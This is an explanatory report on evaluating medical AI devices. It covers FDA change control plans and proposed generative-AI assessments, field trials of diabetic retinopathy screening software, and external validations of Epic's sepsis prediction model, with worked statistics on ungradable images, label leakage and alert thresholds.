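| A study without results by age or sex | The maker never calculated them, or left them out of the summary | A new analysis of the same patients, or publication |

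The distinction changes the main result of the 903-device study. The share of devices with a clinical study would be about 76% if every maker in the unclear group had done one, and about 56% if none had. The data therefore don't show that 44% of the devices had no clinical testing.

An unpublished study, though, is of limited use to a hospital choosing a product. FDA clearance means that reviewers found the evidence sufficient for the intended use, but it doesn't show a hospital with many elderly patients and old X-ray machines how the software performed on similar people and equipment. Publishing the results by subgroup, with the number of patients in each, would let hospitals judge this for themselves and would cost little compared with new research. Makers may object that this would help competitors or invite criticism of small subgroups, but a subgroup too small to withstand that criticism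 gives hospitals little assurance that the software works for those patients.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

The FDA's traditional system is designed for devices that change little after authorisation. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which is awkward for software that its maker could improve with every new batch of images.

Since 2022, American law has allowed device makers to include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

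A plan for the chest X-ray program might work like this:

- The maker may retrain the model on images from additional makes of X-ray machine. It may not add a new disease or extend the program to children, because either would change the intended use.
- It must run the old and new versions on the same images, none of which it used for training.
- Overall sensitivity and specificity may not fall by more than one percentage point, and sensitivity may not fall by more than three points in any listed subgroup.
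- If the new version fails any of these tests, hospitals keep the old one. If it passes, the maker tells users what has changed.

These tests are meant to catch faults like the one Waymo's August 2025 release introduced, where an improvement broke something else. They work only if the subgroups are large enough. In the subgroup of 20 patients, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by five points, which exceeds the three-point limit and would block the update. A maker could avoid that by leaving the subgroup out of the plan, but then nobody would check how updates affect those patients.

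Reusing the same test images also weakens the protection. If engineers test 20 equally good retrained versions on images from 500 patients with the disease and release the one with the best score, luck alone could raise that score by about two points. The protocol should therefore limit how often the maker can use a test set, or require new images.

Under a change control plan, the FDA agrees in advance to particular changes and the tests for them. It therefore relies less on the company's general competence than regulators would under the Dutch proposal to audit how carmakers manage their AI. However, the plan covers only changes the maker could foresee.

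### Examining software as a doctor

This type of test does not fit generative AI well, because generative AI produces text or images. A chest X-ray program gives one answer to one question, but a generative program might answer any question in many wordings, give different answers to the same question, and shift during a conversation from giving general information to telling a patient what to do.

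According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026. It has given some such devices "breakthrough" designation, which offers makers closer contact with the agency during development and faster review but does not allow them to sell the device. Devices with this designation include a patient-facing program from RecovryAI and, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), software that drafts radiology reports.

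On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. One idea is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify (FDA, 2026). The maker would first test the program against set benchmarks, much as a medical student sits written exams, and then confirm its performance in clinical work, much as a junior doctor practises under supervision. According to The National Law Review (2026), the second step could also be done in a simulation.

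The amount of testing would depend on how independently the program acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives examples ranging from a program that reports a risk score to one that prescribes medication by itself.

Nobody tests a doctor or an AI device on every possible patient. Examiners test doctors on a wide range of problems and infer that those who do well will handle others. That inference is safer for people, who mostly share the same basic understanding, than for software. A program may pass a difficult exam and then make a mistake that no doctor would, or its training data may have included the exam questions.

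Variable answers also make testing longer. A program that gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 100 will pass 99% of the time if examiners ask only once. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that dangerous answers occur in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 would take 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. A person or a reliable program would also have to judge whether the answers in each conversation were dangerous.

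The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq. That could bring useful products to patients sooner. But monitoring detects only errors that somebody notices, and a patient who follows plausible but wrong advice may never report it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors have asked the agency to hold makers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

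The discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year and to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general.

### Whether to require more

Some companies want less testing before sale. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to let companies that have one cleared product of certain types launch similar products without a 510(k), if they met conditions such as monitoring the software in use. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that the American system is burdensome and less suited to fast-changing AI than Europe's. It also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if the software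 got worse.

The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. It replied, Carey reports, that a radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also disclosed that over several years it had put every 510(k) for one type of detection software on hold, each partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of those makers already had a similar product on the market. This is good evidence that experience with one product doesn't guarantee sound testing of the next, and that FDA review catches weaknesses before sale. It might also mean that the FDA's requirements are hard to understand, which would support part of the company's complaint.

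Others want more testing, especially at several hospitals, and the statistical case for this is strong. Suppose a program's true sensitivity averages 92% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of four percentage points because their patients, machines and routines differ.

| Test set | Apparent margin of error | Actual margin for hospitals in general |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ill patients from one hospital | ±2.4 points | ±8 points |
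| 2,000 ill patients from one hospital | ±1.2 points | ±8 points |
| 50 ill patients from each of ten hospitals | ±2.4 points | ±3.4 points |

Quadrupling the number of patients at one hospital makes the result look more precise but hardly improves it as a guide to performance at other hospitals. Spreading the original 500 patients across ten hospitals more than halves the real uncertainty. TechTarget reports that the researchers who counted 1,357 devices want the FDA to require makers of Class II and III devices to register prospective trials before clearance. They also want makers to validate devices in the populations that will use them.

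European law already requires some of this. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers of most diagnostic software must give a clinical evaluation to a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. They can rely on data from an equivalent device, but under tighter conditions than in a 510(k). The EU's AI Act will also require training and test data that adequately represent the people and settings the product is for. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives August 2028 as the new start date for this requirement for AI in products such as medical devices. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA's reviewers decide for each device how representative the data must be.

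The Paragon Health Institute, an American health-policy think tank, opposes requiring outside certification or checks of training data. Its report, *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), accepts that AI devices often work less reliably on real patients than in tests, but argues that a mandate could be costly without solving the problem. A certifier would need images of many diseases from many types of machine, experts to label them, and a new assessment after each update. Rural hospitals might be unable to afford the resulting products. A dataset with the right mix of ages and races could still contain images that are all rather alike, so patients with unusual anatomy would remain at risk.

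Coleman is right that demographic variety alone proves little, and that a result for a whole population does not show whether the software will work for one patient. The cost argument depends on how many hospitals share the cost. If a ten-hospital test cost $1 million and 500 hospitals bought the software, the test would add $2,000 to each hospital's cost. With only 20 buyers it would add $50,000, which could keep a useful product for a rare disease off the market. But without such a test, each hospital has to check the software or trust it, and small rural hospitals are least able to check it.

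As an alternative, Coleman proposes voluntary "Digital Similarity Analysis". Before the device reads a patient's image, another program would compare the image with those used to develop and test the device. If the image was very different, the doctor could choose not to use the device, look for confirmation, or give its answer less weight. This check is similar to a car's monitoring of whether it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), and it could catch a scanner or patient unlike any in the pre-sale tests.

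However, the comparison program would itself need testing for false alarms and missed warnings, like Tesla's software for detecting a poor camera view. An image can also look familiar and still mislead the device, as images of small collapsed lungs did in the X-ray example. The maker would find that weakness only by testing the device on enough patients with that condition.

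## Eye screening for diabetes: from the trial to the clinic

Some medical software already checks whether an image is good enough to read. IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, gives no result when the photographs are too poor. In 2018 the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. It was the first diagnostic AI system authorised by the FDA to work without a clinician interpreting the image. The company now calls it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. IDx-DR did well in a trial in ordinary clinics. Later studies of similar products found that much depends on how many patients get no result and what happens to them next.

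### What the software looks for

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In diabetic retinopathy these vessels bulge, bleed and leak fatty deposits. In the most advanced stage, called proliferative, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye or pull the retina loose. Patients can also develop diabetic macular oedema, in which fluid collects in the macula, the part of the retina used for reading and recognising faces.

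Patients often notice nothing until the damage is serious, so someone with a false "no disease" result has little reason to seek another opinion. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce that risk. If screening misses a mild case, the next annual check may still catch it in time, but for a severe case that check may be too late.

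IDx-DR works in four steps:

1. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the middle of the macula.
2. The software checks the focus, exposure, colour and area covered. If the images fail, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts uses drops to widen the pupils.
3. Separate detectors search for each type of damage, such as bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
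4. Another program combines their findings and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, which calls for a visit to an eye specialist.

### Ten clinics and four hours of training

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that in 2017 enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary-care clinics. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training.

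For the reference standard, certified photographers took wide, stereoscopic images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the photographs the software used. They also took cross-sectional scans of the macula. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's results.

| | Participants |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
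| Had a complete reference grade | 852 |
| Also received a result from the software | 819 |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% after statistical adjustment. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the people with a reference grade.

Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, respectively. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did. The software flagged all 16 people with proliferative disease, the most serious cases.

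The trial design was strong because it tested the software, camera and operator together, on the kind of patients the device was for. An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and less selective choice of patients. A hospital relying on the laboratory figure alone would have expected the device to miss 3 of every 100 cases rather than 13.

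IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff led the company. To guard against interference, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

### What the trial left out

The trial used one model of camera. The company later wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast image per eye and covers less of the retina, so it ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The requirement for two images of each eye also causes problems outside trials. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* notes that this requirement can exclude patients with only one eye, and reports that IDx-DR could not analyse 7.8% of patients because images were missing.

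Abràmoff and colleagues excluded people who had blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight. That matches the intended use, screening people without symptoms, but a busy clinic might photograph people with symptoms anyway. The trial also did not follow patients to see whether those with a positive result reached a specialist or kept their sight.

The 73 people who completed the procedures but had no usable comparison also differed from the rest. Nearly half had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the others. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two percentages, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The software was not the only cause of the missing comparisons, since 40 of the 73 people lacked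 a complete reference grade.

The other 33 had a reference grade, but the software rejected their images. Ten of them had more than mild disease. If those ten count as missed, the software identified 173 of the 208 people with more than mild disease, or 83%. If everyone whose images were rejected had seen a specialist, the trial's screening would have found 183 of the 208, or 88%. These figures differ only modestly because the software rejected so few people's images.

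### A dark room and a slow connection

Refusals were far more common when Google tried its own retinopathy software in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for results. The software could in principle produce a result in less than ten minutes.

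For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses using the system at eleven clinics over eight months. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and at one clinic, where people had been waiting since six in the morning, the connection was so slow that staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

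Patients whose images the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected a photograph in which they could see no disease. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study, and eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records so that patients did not have to travel unnecessarily.

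The quality check worked as its designers intended, but under the clinics' lighting, workload and internet conditions, it often had to refuse images. Room lighting is an operating condition for a device like this, as fog is for a car, and a test on stored photographs does not cover it.

A related study, with some of the same authors, measured accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both.

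These results are consistent with the nurses' complaints, because software can match a specialist on the images it reads and still make a clinic's work harder. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in the Thai study. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues referred 31.5% of patients, but that total combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor vision and images that the software could not grade.

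### Seven algorithms on the same photographs

Each of these studies tested one product on its own patients, so their figures are a poor basis for choosing between products. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) instead ran seven algorithms from five companies on the same 311,604 photographs from 23,724 US veterans screened at clinics in the Seattle and Atlanta areas between 2006 and 2018.

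In *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*, some of the same researchers report that the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%. Among 100 veterans who needed a referral, the least sensitive algorithm would therefore have missed 49 and the most sensitive 14. According to *Retinal Physician*, one algorithm found only 74% of proliferative cases, significantly fewer than the human graders found.

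The algorithms had to analyse every photograph regardless of quality. This may partly explain the low scores, because a product designed to reject blurred images would normally not grade them. But the clinics had taken those photographs, and somebody had to decide what to do about the patients. The study named the five companies but did not match them to their results, so a hospital could not tell which products had performed poorly.

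### What newer studies found

Google's software has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or its sister company Verily, checked one image from each of 4,537 randomly sampled patients across 45 sites. Among images that could be graded, sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The software rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so every patient known to have severe disease was referred.

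This result is reassuring, but the sample contained only 146 severe cases. By the rule of three, zero misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed about 450 more.

The software rejected 20.9% of the images, and the rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. American ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1% of the same sample, so a better program could not have graded every image. However, the ophthalmologists could grade at least 351 (37%) of the 947 images that the software rejected. Nobody knows how many of the eyes were diseased in the images that neither could grade.

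The best recent comparison between products comes from England. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compares eight systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, which has an ethnically mixed and relatively poor population. This time the researchers named each product alongside its results. However, they had invited 25 companies, and those that expected to do badly had reason to decline.

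| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for disease needing referral | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Sensitivity for proliferative disease | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| False alarms among people with no visible retinopathy | 4.3% | 61.4% |

These sensitivities are much higher than those for the American veterans, but the studies differ in important ways. English clinics widen every patient's pupils before photographing them, which usually improves the images. Rudnicka and colleagues also counted an unreadable image as a positive result, because in the planned system it would go to a human grader. Under that rule, a program that classified every image as unreadable would have a sensitivity of 100%, and only its false alarms would show that it was useless. Retinal Physician calculates that the best of the eight systems would spare human graders 77% of their cases and the worst only 26%.

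Other studies leave the rejected images out of their analysis. A review quoted in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found about 30 that had done so. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, tested software that works offline, which solves the problem of slow connections. But it also assessed accuracy only in people whose images could be graded, and few of them had disease that needed a referral.

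### A thousand patients, two hundred refusals

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have disease that needs treatment. The software rejects the images of 200 people, and disease is as common among them as among the rest. On the images it grades, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

1. The software grades 800 people, including 80 with disease. It finds 72 and misses 8, so the study reports a sensitivity of 90%.
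2. The 200 refused patients include the other 20 people with disease.
3. If nobody examines them, the clinic has found 72 of its 100 diseased patients.

The reported sensitivity would still be 90% if the software had given no result for half the patients. The number of people with the disease that the programme finds also depends on how many of the patients without a result see a specialist. The table assumes that everyone the software flags sees the specialist and that the specialist makes no mistakes.

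| Refused patients who see a specialist | Diseased patients found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Half | 82 |
| All | 92 |

Full attendance may be unlikely. Retinal Physician describes a trial among young people with diabetes in which only 22% of those referred to an eye clinic in the usual way completed the examination, compared with all of those offered AI screening on the spot. If only 22% of refused patients attended, the clinic in the example would find about 76 of its 100 cases.

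The refused patients may also be sicker than the rest. Cataracts make eyes harder to photograph, and both cataracts and long-standing diabetes become more common with age. If disease were twice as common among the refused patients as among the rest, they would include 33 of the 100 cases. The software would find 60 of the other 67, and its reported sensitivity would still be 90%.

Developers have some control over these figures because they set the quality threshold. A stricter threshold removes difficult images, which tends to raise accuracy on those that remain. Brant and colleagues say that Google set its threshold to favour accurate grading and that each institution could in principle have a different one. Readers therefore need the refusal rate to interpret a sensitivity figure.

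### When refusing to grade is safe

For a diagnostic device, refusing to grade is a fallback, like a driverless car stopping when it can't continue. One clear advantage over guessing is that the patient knows nobody has checked the eye yet. Retinopathy also tends to develop over years, so a short wait for a second examination does most people little harm.

Other software gives a result for almost every eye. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a trial at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders could not grade 50 of 686 eyes, many of them because of cataracts. The software classified only 4 of the 50 as ungradable and gave a result for the other 46. Some of those results may have been right, but there was no reference grade to check them against.

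Software can most safely refuse to grade an image when someone can deal with the problem before the patient leaves. IDx-DR's operators did this with eye drops, which 23.6% of participants needed before the software would give a result. The next best option is for a specialist to look at the image remotely, as the Thai researchers arranged. If specialists could grade 37% of refused images, as in the Indian sample, 74 of the 200 patients in the example would avoid a journey.

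The remaining 126 would still have to travel, and if most never did, refusing could do more harm than grading poor images badly. Suppose the software graded all 200 and found half of the 20 diseased patients. The clinic would then find 82 of its 100 cases, the same number as when half the refused patients see a specialist. If fewer than half went, grading the poor images would find more disease than refusing them. But the software would also tell ten people with disease that their eyes were healthy, and some might skip their next check. A sensible compromise is to act on a positive result from a poor image but never to treat a negative one as an all-clear.

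Refusals can also harm patients whose photographs were good. In the example, the software flags 144 people, half of them correctly, and refuses to grade 200 more, so most of the 344 people sent to the specialist are sent because of a bad image. If the specialist has 250 appointments, 94 people must wait, and some of them may have severe disease. Seeing patients with a positive result first would reduce the harm, but undetected cases among the refused would then wait longest.

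This could quickly overwhelm a health service. Thailand, for example, aimed to screen 60% of its people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If the software gave no result for a fifth of them and each had to see a retina specialist, that would add 540,000 visits a year, or 2,700 for each of the country's 200 specialists, on top of visits by patients with positive results.

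## The Epic sepsis model: accuracy at a new hospital

A hospital patient with sepsis may have only hours to be treated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes sepsis as an uncontrolled inflammatory response to a severe infection, which stops organs from working properly. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 adults die of it in hospital or leave for hospice care.

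Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best early, but the first signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If the delay itself causes that increase, waiting six hours would raise a 10% risk of death to between 12% and 13%.

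Software that checks every patient's record several times an hour could shorten the delay. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which released such a program in 2018. Independent tests found the program much less accurate than Epic had reported, and Epic released a revised version in 2022.

### From routine data to an alert

The program uses data that staff have already recorded, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. Every 15 or 20 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff receive an alert.

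Epic's first version used logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Its predictors included antibiotics. A hypothetical model of this kind might start every patient at −5, then add 0.8 for a fever and 0.7 for a fast pulse. The total of −3.5 gives a probability of 2.9%. If a doctor then orders antibiotics and the model adds 1.5 for the order, the total rises to −2 and the probability to 12%. With an alert threshold of 6%, the doctor's order would trigger the alert.

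### What Michigan found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had built the model on data from three other organisations. The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the federal surveillance criteria, or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The table shows the results at a threshold of 6.

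| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program's sensitivity was only 33%, although it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Choosing the same number of stays at random would have found about 463 cases, so the program did less than twice as well as chance. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

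Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. The program flagged 843 patients who had sepsis, and 660 of them received antibiotics promptly. An alert could have sped up treatment only for the other 183, or one in every 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

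Epic was right that each hospital has to balance missed cases against false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The threshold was not unusual either. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts.

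The 183 patients matter if staff would have acted on the alerts despite so many false ones. Epic's argument about tuning has the most support, because the revised version, which hospitals tune to their own data, has performed better. But that argument also implies that a hospital switching on the first version couldn't rely on Epic's published accuracy.

### Why the same model does worse elsewhere

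The model's accuracy was also low outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and gives a pooled AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the studies' results (99.7%) was due to something other than chance.

Some of the difference in accuracy between hospitals comes from their patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A fever or an abnormal blood count is weaker evidence of sepsis in someone who is having chemotherapy.

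The AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. When Dutta and colleagues tested the revised version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, the patient went home from the emergency department in 68% of the visits. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from that department. The model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis, so including many such patients raises the overall AUC without helping doctors with the difficult cases.

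Hospitals also differ in how they record care. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic developed the first version using cases billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise.

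Changing the definition can change the result even when the patients and scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared three established definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases among 198,494 visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

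How early a warning appears to be also depends on the definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At one threshold in the Mass General Brigham test, the median alert came 3.4 hours before that time. An alert can therefore come before the defined onset but after clinicians would have started treatment, though clinicians are probably quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey about it than on a busy ward.

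### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

A model that uses blood culture orders can appear to predict sepsis when its score rises only because a doctor already suspected sepsis and ordered the test. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran and colleagues measured its possible effect on the first version of the Epic model in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They evaluated the same model three times, each time using only predictions made before a certain point.

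| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which can rise in sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders was placed before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, an alert at that stage gave staff almost no useful information.

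The test method may explain some of the fall. It used each patient's highest score, and patients who never needed treatment had more time to reach a high score. Doctors also order lactate tests and cultures when sepsis is only one possibility, so an alert after the first order might still be useful. But the top row is clearly the wrong figure for a hospital that wants earlier treatment, because it counts alerts that arrived after the diagnosis.

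### The revised model

More than 100 organisations were still using the 2018 model in August 2025. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The revised version combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

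The 2026 study covered 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one so that it found 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
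| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so the revision is an improvement. The revision also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor's first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

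Hospitals can't simply copy one another's thresholds. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. The model did worse at the two systems that consisted only of specialist centres, where patients had more complicated conditions and more often developed sepsis after admission.

The last column covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage. If these patients are counted as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%. The published sensitivity applies only to patients for whom the software could give a usable result, like the eye-screening figures that leave out unreadable images.

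False alarms also remain a problem. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Do the alerts help patients?

These accuracy figures don't measure whether patients lived longer. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study had found a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model's first version.

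That study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify them, so better detection of mild cases could have produced much of the fall. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients died before the change. If staff then recorded 60 more patients with mild cases, all of whom survived, the odds of death would fall by 43% even if the alerts saved nobody.

Tarabichi, who worked on the four-system study, had earlier run a randomised trial in an emergency department, where sending alerts to doctors and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics. Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although earlier treatment does not by itself show that more patients survived. The pharmacists may have mattered as much as the model, since they had a clear job to do when an alert arrived.

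The best-known prospective evidence on deaths concerns a different program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. At five hospitals, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the program's alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill they were. The result is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow responses, and wards that confirm alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways.

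### When COVID-19 arrived

A model can also become less useful at a hospital that already uses it. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined the alerts there and at 23 other hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

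| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so they had fewer patients, who were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, having fewer patients would have raised the share of patients with an alert to only about 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 extra alerts a day, when staff were already overstretched.

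The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill people. Even so, many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and that response might not have suited patients with a virus. This distribution shift took weeks, but a new laboratory machine or a redesigned form could change a model's inputs overnight.

### How a hospital can check for itself

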